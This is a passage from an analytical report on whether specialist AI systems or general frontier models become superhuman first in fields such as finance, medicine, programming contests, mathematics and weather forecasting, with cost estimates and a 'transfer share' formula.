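Limits on speed or cost can make a specialist worth funding even if its answers are no better. If it saves one cent per answer on 10 billion answers a year, it saves $100 million, enough to repay the cost in the example within a year. Batteries impose a similar limit, which Thompson and Spanuth say is why so much of a phone's chip is specialised. General models can reduce this disadvantage. Drexler described models that activate only the parts relevant to each input, which could increase their capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computing. Developers can also shrink an adapted model. Being cheaper or faster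 doesn't make a system superhuman unless speed is part of the task, as in steering a machine that has to react within milliseconds.

Regulatory approval can either protect a specialist's sales or delay them until the protection is gone. If approval takes two years, the general model will have caught up by the time the specialist in the example goes on sale. If the general model also needs two years for approval, the specialist still gets two years of protected sales, but because they come later, it has to earn $81 million a year instead of $62 million to return 15%. If customers can use the general model without approval, the specialist gets no protected sales. Approval also doesn't preserve the specialist's technical lead, since a general model may be the best in the world at a task for years before a hospital can legally rely on it.

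Owning what the specialist system produces may be the most valuable protection, because those products can keep their value after the system loses its lead. A developer that charges for each use loses its customers when a better model appears. If it used its two-year lead to find and patent a material, the patent would still be worth something afterwards. One patent worth $100 million would repay the whole cost of the system, even if the system never had a paying user.

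Ownership also lets a developer collect more of the value it creates. Stigler gives the example of the Aluminum Company of America, which faced more competition from copper in electrical cable than it did in other products. The company could make the cable itself and sell it for less than it charged for raw aluminium, while keeping the price of raw aluminium high for other buyers. A developer that sells predictions to all customers at one price has the same difficulty, since a prediction may be worth $1,000 to one customer and $10 million to another. It could take a share of the second customer's product instead, or make the product itself. But this means paying for everything else the product needs, and a frontier lab with more capital can do the same.

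### Funders who don't need to sell anything

A specialist system can be worth funding without any outside customers if it saves its funder enough money. In 2013, Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. It developed its own specialised chip, the Tensor Processing Unit. Experts put the fixed cost in the tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed that the chip improved performance by as much as seven years of normal progress would have, and that the project was worthwhile because of the data centres it no longer had to build.

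A parent company can fund a specialist AI system on the same reasoning. The system pays for itself if it saves the company's other businesses $50 million a year for two years. These parent companies often train general models too. Their specialist systems are the least exposed to competition from general models, because the parent would own both and could run whichever was better.

A public agency can count benefits that a private developer can't charge for. Suppose a specialist flood-warning system costs $100 million and would prevent $300 million of damage a year. A developer might collect only $20 million a year, because people who haven't paid hear the warnings too. If the system stayed ahead of general models for two years, the developer would lose $60 million, but the public would avoid $600 million of damage. Even if the agency expected a general model to catch up in six months, the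 system would prevent $150 million of damage by then, which is more than it cost.

Public funding is also limited, because an agency's budget doesn't grow automatically when its system succeeds, and a legislature can cut it for unrelated reasons. Agencies tend to publish their data, which helps every specialist in the field. But frontier labs can download the data too, so specialists lose the protection that private measurements would give them.

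## Testing whether general spending buys skill in a given field

A frontier lab can outspend the specialists in a field and still have a weaker system, because much of its research money goes to skills the field doesn't need. To predict skill from spending, a funder has to estimate how much of the general spending helps in that field.

### The transfer share

We call this fraction the transfer share, t. If $100 of general research helps seismologists as much as $2 spent directly on seismology, t is 2% for seismology. We introduced t as an accounting device for this reference, and nobody has measured it directly.

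Let G be general spending and S specialist spending over the same period. As a first approximation, general models lead in a field when

t × G > S

The break-even value of t is S ÷ G. In biology, the five labs spent roughly eleven times as much as the specialist companies, so the break-even value is about 9%. In a field where the labs outspend specialists 1,000 to one, it is 0.1%.

The formula assumes that both sides spend equally well and that returns don't diminish. It also uses a single number for t, although money spent teaching a model to reason more carefully surely helps in more fields than money spent teaching it to use a web browser.

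We can also use the result of a trial to put a bound on t. If a general model's developer spent 50 times as much as the specialist's, t is above 2% for that task if the general model wins and below that if it loses. We therefore learn very little from a general model's win at 1,000 to one, but a loss at that ratio would mean that hardly any of the lab's money is helping.

Many developers of "specialised" models start from a general model and train it further. The result still counts as a general model, with the extra training as an adaptation cost, but it needs its own version of the formula because so many published trials involve one. If G₀ is the spending behind the base model and s is what the developer then spends on the field, the adapted model leads a newer general model when

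s > t × (G − G₀)

If t is 1%, G is 1,000 and G₀ is 800, s has to exceed 2. A developer starting from nothing would have to spend more than 10. If G then grows to 2,000, a developer still using the old base has to spend more than 12.

### When the threshold is cheap

Both formulas compare systems at one moment, so they don't show which system became superhuman first. A specialist can pass the best human experts while general spending is still small, and it will have been first even if general models overtake it later.

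Suppose it takes $50 million of directly useful research to beat the experts in some field. Specialists spend $25 million a year, general spending starts at $100 million a year and triples annually, and t is 1%.

| Year | Specialist spending so far ($ million) | General spending that year ($ million) | Useful general spending so far ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 300 | 4 |
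| 3 | 75 | 900 | 13 |
| 4 | 100 | 2,700 | 40 |
| 5 | 125 | 8,100 | 121 |
| 6 | 150 | 24,300 | 364 |

The specialists pass the experts at the end of year 2, and the general model passes them early in year 5. If the threshold were $200 million, the general model would reach it in year 6 and the specialists in year 8. So general models pass the experts first only if t × G reaches the threshold before S does. In chess, the threshold was low enough for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion in 1997, long before anyone sold a general model.

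### Finance

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, built a language model for finance, BloombergGPT, in 2023. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training it at $2.67 million, for 650,000 chip-hours and 708 billion tokens of text. About half of the text was financial.

A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on eight financial datasets. It compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores and with those of small models, each trained by other researchers for a single task. The first three rows of the table are F1 scores, which penalise both missed items and false ones, and the last is the percentage of correct answers.

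| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering linked questions about company figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task tested except finding names. GPT-NeoX, an earlier general model, scored 61.0 on that task without Bloomberg's financial text, so that text probably doesn't explain the exception. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, Bloomberg spent about 1/37 as much, and GPT-4's wins imply that t is above 2.7% for those tasks. The datasets were public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers in training. None of the systems was superhuman at the linked questions, on which human experts scored 89.4.

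The small models are better evidence for specialists. A simple statistical model trained on similar agreements beat GPT-4 by 26 points at finding names. When trained on general text instead, it scored only 17.2, so nearly all its skill came from a cheap set of closely matched examples. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) describes the same split in the wider literature, where financial training helps a lot with classification but doesn't close the gap to frontier models in complex reasoning.

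More recent tests involve whole research tasks. *FrontierFinance* (2026) has 220 investment questions with detailed marking criteria, all written by finance experts. An in-house system from the company Samaya scored 56%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2% at roughly 2.2 times the cost. This is a win for a specialised product, although the benchmark seems to be Samaya's own. Claude ran in an open-source harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and the benchmark's developers found that the harness strongly affected scores. Samaya's advantage may therefore come from better software around a general model.

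*JFinBench* (2026), a set of 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial certification exams, bears more directly on t. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark, but open-weight models remain well behind in Japanese finance. *JFinBench* suggests that open models have nearly caught up only in the fields their makers prioritise. If so, t is high in coding partly because labs spend so much on coding directly, and little of that money improves performance on Japanese tax law.

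### Medicine

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions. Researchers at Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, tested whether GPT-4 could match it without further training (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*). On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 81.4% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%.

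The researchers then improved the prompt. For each exam question, a program picked the five most similar questions from a training set and showed them to GPT-4 with worked explanations that GPT-4 had written itself. The researchers had discarded any explanations that reached a wrong answer. GPT-4 answered each exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer counted. Its score rose to 90.2%.

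So the general model lost without adaptation but won after a very cheap one. GPT-4 evidently had most of the medical knowledge already. But PaLM 2 and GPT-4 were different base models, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. The exam material was also public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions in training. If its real score was the same as Med-PaLM 2's, it would need to have memorised about 27% of the questions to reach 90.2%. Nori and colleagues found no signs of memorisation, though their method couldn't rule it out.

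Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is a cleaner way to measure the value of medical training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with questions about biomedical papers and found a significant difference in only one pair of models. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to avoid leaked questions, tested 38 models. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. The small medical model MedGemma scored 5.9%, nearly matching the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash, so medical training can still make sense for a hospital that needs a small model.

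#### Two trials of OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared it and a rival tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with three frontier general models, and the general models performed better. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study with newer models in June 2026, and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed.

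Peer reviewers had objected that general models might have trained on the benchmark answers, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models won again. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It accused the researchers of having an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system for an in-house medical AI and it had refused. The researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their interests as the rules required.

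*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialist tool, to three general models. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and rated the two equal in the rest. Across all three general models, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, and it also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

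This trial had far more graders, but OpenEvidence ran the survey and the questions came from its own users. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, so some of its advantage probably came from using its own users' questions. The general models could search the web but received little help from their prompts, whereas prompting had raised GPT-4's score by almost nine points in 2023.

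OpenEvidence is probably better for quick answers with references, at least for a doctor who types a question into each system. That may be due more to how the company finds and presents sources than to deeper knowledge of medicine. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses but uses a general model for tricky cases.

### Programming contests

In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training its general model o1 further on programming and adding a human-designed contest strategy. Contestants solve six problems worth 600 points in total and may submit up to 50 programs for each.

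For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and submitted the highest-ranked ones. OpenAI reports in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that the system scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. It would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, with 10,000 submissions per problem, so it often wrote better programs than the ones it submitted.

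OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next general model, o3, which scored 396 within the 50-submission limit. It used only about 1,000 programs per problem and no hand-built strategy. During training, o3 had learned to check its faster solution against a slow, simple program that it also wrote. On the contest site Codeforces, further training and the hand-built strategy together raised o1's rating from 1673 to 2214, and an early version of o3 reached 2724 without the strategy.

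The second formula predicts this result when G grows quickly and a specialist keeps its old base. But OpenAI trained o3 later than the specialist and with much more compute, and presumably spent a good deal of that compute on programming. The trial supports a high transfer share, but it can't separate the effect of general reasoning from that of direct training in code.

Specialisation did much better in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapted Nvidia model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, that scored 535.4 on that year's IOI problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. Nvidia's researchers ran the model during the contest, before the problems were public, and under the same time and submission limits, but the organisers did not supervise the run. The researchers believe it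 is the first AI system to outscore the top human on any IOI problem set.

For each problem, the model wrote 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from one another, then used the scores to guide the next round. It did this for four rounds and wrote 1,000 programs in the fifth. During development, repeated rounds on the 2025 problems had raised an earlier version's score from 344 to 502. The 2026 run used up to 760 chips for ten hours, which would cost at most $76,000 even at $10 per chip-hour.

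Specialists built on a strong base can therefore be first at a task even when labs spend vastly more. But Nvidia's researchers didn't run any closed frontier model under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that adaptation beat the best general models. They also trained Ultra-CC on solutions written by GLM-5.2, an open-weight general model. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Ultra-CC in single attempts at the 2025 problems, 66.0% to 59.4%.

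Specialisation helped a small model more. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano uses 3 billion parameters at a time, and contest training raised its single-attempt score from 21.7% to 48.5%. The unadapted Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses 18 times as many parameters at a time, scored lower, at 45.5%.

### Mathematics

In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialist systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

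A year later, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 on the 2025 problems. It read them in English and finished within the contest's time limit. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35. The general models did better under stricter conditions, but they worked on different problems and had the benefit of an extra year of progress. AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, so general research had contributed to it too. A score of 35 earned a gold medal but isn't superhuman, since some students get full marks.

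Unsolved problems are a harder standard. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, would limit how far the number of primes can differ from a well-known estimate. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. The model failed, but Anthropic reports that the attempt led to a new result in related mathematics. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* rightly reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

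Three months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had Claude begin with an easier version of the problem, then steered it towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day.

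The proof is superhuman by the definition used for tasks, because mathematicians without AI had failed for more than 150 years. But Alpöge and Claude produced it together, so we can't infer that Claude would have found it alone. The use of Lean doesn't shift credit to specialist systems, because Lean checked the argument but didn't supply the ideas, whereas AlphaProof itself searched for proofs. Claude also wasn't compared with a specialist, so we don't know how a system built only for mathematics would have done with the same budget.

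### Scientific questions and designs

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, finds that specialised models often outperform much larger general ones. It suggests that this is because specialised models don't waste capacity on casual conversation and learn the symbols and rules of their field more thoroughly. The finding depends on which tasks and general models the original researchers chose.

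One of the closest results comes from *SciMDR* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about scientific papers, including their figures. Training raised the model's score from 19.8 to 49.1, between GPT-5.1's 47.2 and GPT-5.2's 49.9. Such a small model also costs far less to run. But the same team wrote the test, so it may favor a model trained on the team's own examples.

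Training on the nuclear fusion literature improved an older open-weight model but left it well behind a newer general model. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that the training raised the older model's score on 250 questions by 10.7 points, from about 30 to about 40. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 69.2. By the second formula, the developers' spending on fusion improved their model less than the general progress it had missed would have. They might get a better fusion model for the same money by starting from a newer base model.

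General models also led in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on questions about experiments and requires them to interpret visual evidence. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. These averages are weak evidence of what scientific training adds, because there were only four specialised models and the models differed in size and release date. The best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0% and beat several mid-tier general models.

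Answering questions about science is still mostly a language task. *SciDesignBench* (2026) comes closer to physical work by asking models to design things such as alloys, reactors and drug doses, which simulators then score. Of the seven general models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall success rate, at only 29.0%. The simulators could usually read the models' answers, so most failures were errors in the science. The benchmark included no specialist system for comparison, and newer general models may do better.

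### A pattern to test

These trials suggest that t is high where the work consists of language or code and the answers can be checked automatically. Pretraining supplies most of the relevant knowledge, and a lab can then reward correct answers millions of times without paying an expert to mark them. Habits a model learns this way, such as testing an idea and correcting it, are also useful in other fields.

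The transfer share should be low in fields where the data consists of physical measurements, because general models have been trained on few of them. A lab that wants the missing data has to buy it or run the experiments, both of which are direct spending on the field.

Programming and mathematics fit the first half of the pattern well. Work in medicine and investment research also mostly involves language, but people have to judge the answers. General and specialist models perform more similarly in trials there, and the result can depend on who wrote the questions. The simulator results suggest that an automatic check isn't enough when a model lacks the physical knowledge to make good attempts.

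The second half has less support, because none of these trials compares a general model with a specialist on raw measurements. Weather, biology and chip design are better tests. A general model would be strong evidence against the pattern if it beat the best weather model using the same raw observations, without calling another forecasting system. So would a coding model trained from scratch on code alone, if it beat the frontier models on a small budget.

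A general model could also make up for its lack of physical knowledge by writing the code to train a specialist. The specialist would then be the first to become superhuman at the task.

### Errors of reading

The easiest mistake is to compare scores without checking how much compute each system used. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If it can recognise the right answer, it will look far better than an equally skilled model given a single attempt. The fairest comparison gives both systems the same amount of compute for answering and reports the cost of training separately. A funder who only wants to know whether a task is possible can ignore the difference in compute.

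To show which kind of system was first, a test should compare the specialist with the general models available when it was released. The decision whether to fund a new specialist should instead rest on a comparison with the general models likely to exist when it is finished. A trial from 2023 is nearly useless for that decision, and even the August verdict on the Riemann hypothesis was out of date by November.

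Leaked test questions usually favour general models, because they train on so much of the web. The safest questions are those that nobody had published when training ended, like the ones Nvidia's researchers used at the IOI. Keeping the questions private also helps, but outsiders then can't check them, which was one of UpToDate's complaints about the *Nature Medicine* trial. Specialist systems can get a similar advantage if their developers write the training examples and the test in the same way.

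Finally, a general model may have called a specialist tool. Researchers can measure the tool's contribution by testing the model with and without it, and testing the tool alone. If the model scores 70 with the tool and 25 without it, and the tool alone scores 68, the tool accounts for nearly all of the combined performance. The estimate of t should then use the model's score of 25.

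## Weather prediction

Specialist systems overtook the best earlier method of weather forecasting in 2023 and 2024, before anyone had shown that a general model could forecast at all. Their developers needed little money, largely because public agencies had already paid for the data.

### The forecast to beat

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, runs the physics-based forecasts that researchers treat as the standard. Its forecasting system starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called an analysis, and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. ECMWF runs the system about 50 times from slightly different starting points. These runs form an ensemble, and their spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

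A weather model is superhuman if its errors are smaller than this ensemble's for the same quantities at the same lead times. (The lead time is how far ahead the forecast looks.) The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, give a version that anyone can work out by hand:

CRPS = average error of the runs − half the average difference between pairs of runs

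Suppose three runs forecast 18, 20 and 22°C, and the actual temperature is 21°C. Their average error is 1.67 and the average difference between them is 2.67. The score is the error minus half the difference, which is 0.33. Three runs that all forecast 20°C would score 1, which is worse, because they were all wrong and there was no spread between them to indicate uncertainty.

### How a learned model forecasts

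A learned weather model contains none of the physics equations. Developers train it on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly global reconstruction of more than six decades of past weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by feeding old observations through one version of its physics model, which estimates the weather in places where nobody was measuring it.

*Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a small model from the University of Cambridge. Otter represents the globe as a grid of 121 by 240 points. Each point has six quantities, such as temperature and humidity, at 13 heights, and four more at the surface, so one snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 2.4 million numbers. The network receives recent snapshots and predicts how every number will change over the next six hours. The training algorithm compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the weights. The training data contains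 about 60,000 snapshots, taken every six hours from 1979 to 2019.

To make a ten-day forecast, the model takes 40 steps, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Small errors grow over these steps, so developers often finish by training the model over several steps in a row.

Training a model to minimise its average error makes its forecasts blurry when the outcome is uncertain. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the single forecast with the lowest expected error is a weak storm spread across both routes, which will never happen. Developers now avoid this by having the model produce many different forecasts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes random numbers as input, so that each draw gives a different forecast. The model is trained directly on CRPS, a score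 that penalises both large errors and false confidence.

These models take little computation to run. According to the supplement to Alet, Andersson and colleagues' *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), a model of this type makes a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one chip. Rühling Cachay and colleagues report that one run of ECMWF's physics model takes about an hour on 96 processors, though it uses a finer grid.

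### GraphCast and GenCast

Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) produced one forecast at a time. It probably beat physics-based forecasts by around 10% at 24 hours on a coarse grid. Diaconu and colleagues report that Otter beats the best physics-based forecast by 9.6% at 24 hours, and that a larger version of Otter roughly matches GraphCast.

GenCast, which followed in 2024, produced an ensemble, so researchers could compare it directly with ECMWF's ensemble. The next table uses scores that Rühling Cachay and colleagues collected for forecasts of 2020 weather. The first quantity, geopotential, describes the height at which air pressure has dropped to about half its sea-level value. Forecasters use it to track large weather systems.

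| Quantity | Lead time | ECMWF physics ensemble | GenCast | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential at 500 hPa | 1 day | 22.4 | 20.2 | 10% |
| | 3 days | 58.3 | 54.3 | 7% |
| | 10 days | 262 | 254 | 3% |
| East–west wind near the ground | 1 day | 0.406 | 0.332 | 18% |
| | 3 days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 13% |
| | 10 days | 1.61 | 1.55 | 4% |

GenCast's advantage shrinks with lead time because the atmosphere is chaotic, which leaves much less for any method to predict after ten days. But GenCast is ahead in every row, so specialist systems had passed the threshold by 2024.

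### The state of the field in late 2026

ECMWF now runs machine-learning models alongside its physics model. Its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, is part of the regular forecasting service, and the centre upgraded it to a second version in May 2026.

*AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes ECMWF's experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which began in December 2026. The new model moves forward a day at a time, so it reaches week six in about 40 steps and has fewer chances to accumulate errors. Skill at this range comes mostly from events that happen a few times a year, so ECMWF kept five years, 2007 to 2011, out of the training data for testing. Overall, the model matches the physics ensemble from week two to week six, which is not a superhuman result. It does better on the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical storms that is an important source of predictability, and forecasts the pattern's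 cloud activity about eight days further ahead than the ensemble does.

Most learned models still rely on a physics model for an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype meant to remove that dependence by learning only from measurements by satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks and produces a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grids of about 100 and 30 kilometres. The prototype uses only some of the available observations, and ECMWF has not yet shown that it can beat the physics ensemble.

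#### WeatherNext 3

Google's WeatherNext 3 combines ECMWF's analysis with satellite images that are at least five hours more recent. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko et al., 2026) compared the model with ECMWF's AI ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026. In the first week of each forecast, WeatherNext 3's errors for the atmosphere above the surface were about 10% smaller on average. The period was short, Google ran the test, and small differences in how the two models' reference data were prepared also affected the scores.

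The improvement over WeatherNext 2 was about 5% for the upper atmosphere, which Rasp and colleagues equate to six extra hours of useful forecast. Google made this gain in a little over a year. Conventional forecasting has gained about a day per decade, so at that rate six hours would have taken two and a half years.

WeatherNext 3 does best on temperature near the ground, where its short-range errors were up to 40% smaller than the physics ensemble's at weather stations not used in its training. The comparison somewhat favors WeatherNext 3 because the physics forecasts had only a simple adjustment for altitude, while forecasters have used statistics to correct such forecasts for local conditions since the 1970s. Wind speed is a fairer test because Google did not train the model on wind measurements from stations, and the improvement there was about 5%.

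The main cyclone result in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) comes from the previous generation of models. The company reports that its cyclone model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. Researchers had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a very fine grid, and they still don't fully understand how a model with a 28-kilometre grid does it so well.

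WeatherNext 3 improved on this only slightly but consistently for storm track and strength. It was also more overconfident about storm strength and size, possibly because the larger model had partly memorised the few thousand storms on record.

Individual WeatherNext 3 runs also have visible faults. Rain maps can show faint hexagons left by the model's internal grid, and temperatures at stations can jump every six hours. These faults largely disappear when users combine the runs, but they matter to anyone who needs one realistic sequence of weather.

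### What a weather model costs to train

Rasp and colleagues report that training WeatherNext 3 took 4.8 chip-years on one generation of Google's chips and 8.9 on a newer one, about 120,000 chip-hours in total. Google doesn't publish a rental price for the newer chip, but the chip-rental company Spheron cites an outside estimate that Anthropic pays about $1.60 an hour for it. Google Cloud has listed an older chip, the v5p, from $4.20 an hour. At those prices, the training run would have cost between $190,000 and $500,000. Even at $10 an hour, it would have cost $1.2 million.

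The table applies the $4.20 price to every model, but the chips differ in speed and price, so the figures are only rough. The chip times come from Rühling Cachay and colleagues, except those for WeatherNext 3 and Otter.

| Model | Developer | Chip-hours | Cost at $4.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3 | Google | 120,000 | $504,000 |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | 47,000 | $198,000 |
| AIFS ensemble, first version | ECMWF | 21,500 | $90,000 |
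| GenCast | Google DeepMind | 3,800 | $16,000 |
| U-Cast | University of California San Diego | 280 | $1,200 |
| Otter, single-forecast version | University of Cambridge | 84 | $350 |

U-Cast roughly equals GenCast on a coarse grid, with a spacing of about 170 kilometres, and beats the physics ensemble on 93% of the combinations of quantity and lead time that its developers tested. A university group can therefore train a superhuman weather model at that resolution for less than the price of a good laptop.

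These are the costs of final runs, and research costs much more. If final runs make up a tenth of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, the research behind WeatherNext 3 used about $5 million of compute. The paper has 25 authors, and if a year's work by each cost $1 million, which is a guess, the total is $30 million. OpenAI's R&D expense in 2025 was $19.18 billion, about 640 times as much. With a transfer share of only 0.16%, OpenAI's general research would contribute as much to weather prediction as Google's whole project.

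General AI research has helped weather forecasting by improving specialist systems. Otter's network design comes from image recognition, with parts borrowed from language models. U-Cast and Otter both use Muon, a training algorithm that other researchers developed for language and image models. When Rühling Cachay and colleagues replaced it with an older algorithm, some of U-Cast's short-range errors grew by up to 15%. Developers of specialist systems can read about such methods for free, so this transfer does little to help general models get ahead.

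### Who pays, and why

Governments pay for most of what a weather model needs. They fund the satellites, the weather stations, ECMWF's daily analysis, and ERA5, which Rasp and colleagues call a major contributor to the field's rapid progress. ECMWF also publishes forecasts and has released the weights of its six-week model. Public agencies don't need sales to justify this spending.

Google supplies WeatherNext 3 forecasts to Search, Maps and the Gemini app, and offers the data to cloud customers. The model also predicts sunshine, cloud and wind at turbine height, which electricity companies need for planning. A few million dollars of compute is a small price for improving products with billions of users. Google has also given away the weights of WeatherNext 2.

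Google also funds work with no obvious buyer. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google is giving the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits. The institute will turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead.

WindBorne has to make its money from weather. The company keeps about 600 balloons in the air, many in places with few other measurements, and uses the readings in its own AI model, WeatherMesh. It raised $37 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $250 million, bringing its total funding to more than $62 million. Dina (2026), in *WindBorne's AI beats the government's weather forecasts*, thinks selling forecasts is now harder than making them. Most of WindBorne's customers are public bodies. The US National Weather Service buys its data, and the Air Force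 and Navy fund research with the company.

Forecasts sell badly because a business can get a very good one free from ECMWF and will pay only for what it lacks. A technical lead also doesn't last long. Dina reports that the version of WeatherMesh released in June 2026 topped public benchmarks, and in September Google claimed first place for WeatherNext 3, citing live evaluations by another company, Brightband. WindBorne's private measurements protect it from competitors better than its model does, and customers can buy the measurements without the model.

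### Did the weak market hold the field back?

Superhuman weather models cost so little to train that weak demand for forecasts hardly mattered, though it could have delayed them if training had been expensive. GenCast's final training run cost about as much as a used car. Specialists therefore reached superhuman forecasting on research budgets, well before spending on general models could have made up for how poorly those models suit weather prediction.

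The timing supports the same conclusion. The main paper describing ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, was published in 2020, and GraphCast appeared in 2023. Richer customers could hardly have brought the result forward by more than about three years unless they had also paid for an earlier reconstruction.

Google's model was cheap only because the data was free. If Google had needed to launch its own satellites and reconstruct 60 years of weather, forecast sales would not have covered the cost. So weather is a poor guide to fields that lack a public data archive, even if their models would be just as cheap to train.

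The weak market probably does more harm to measurement than to modelling. WindBorne has raised over 100 times what WeatherNext 3's training run cost, and its balloons still cover the globe thinly. More balloons would presumably help every forecaster, but WindBorne would be paid for only part of that benefit, so private investors will tend to fund too few.

### Can a general model forecast unaided?

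Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which a language model receives the same starting data as ECMWF's ensemble and forecasts without calling a weather model. Two studies come close.

*Exploring Large Language Models for Climate Forecasting* (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict rainfall for the next 15 days and the next 12 months. Its predictions stayed close to the historical average. That is sensible for rainfall many months away, since day-to-day weather is unpredictable at that range. But its predictions stayed close to the average even when the researchers gave it another model's predictions to work from. The researchers only assumed that this other model, a small network, was reliable, so ignoring it may not have been a mistake. GPT-4o is also more than two years old.

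*AFDBench* (2026) tests whether language models can write the technical discussions that US government forecasters publish with their forecasts. Models without special training scored only 13–14% on its meteorological measure and wrote generic prose. The benchmark gives models the weather data, so it tests their ability to explain the weather more than their ability to predict it.

The format of weather data is a serious obstacle for language models. One of Otter's coarse snapshots contains 2.4 million numbers. If a language model used three tokens for each number, writing a ten-day forecast of 40 steps would take nearly 290 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $2,900, compared with about seven cents of chip time for a 15-day run of Google's cyclone model. A general model could work from maps or summaries instead, but it would lose detail that the specialist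 model keeps.

It would make more sense for a capable general model to write the code for a weather model and train it. An AI agent could train about eight Otters for the price of one of those runs. General models may well speed up forecasting research this way.

### Verdict

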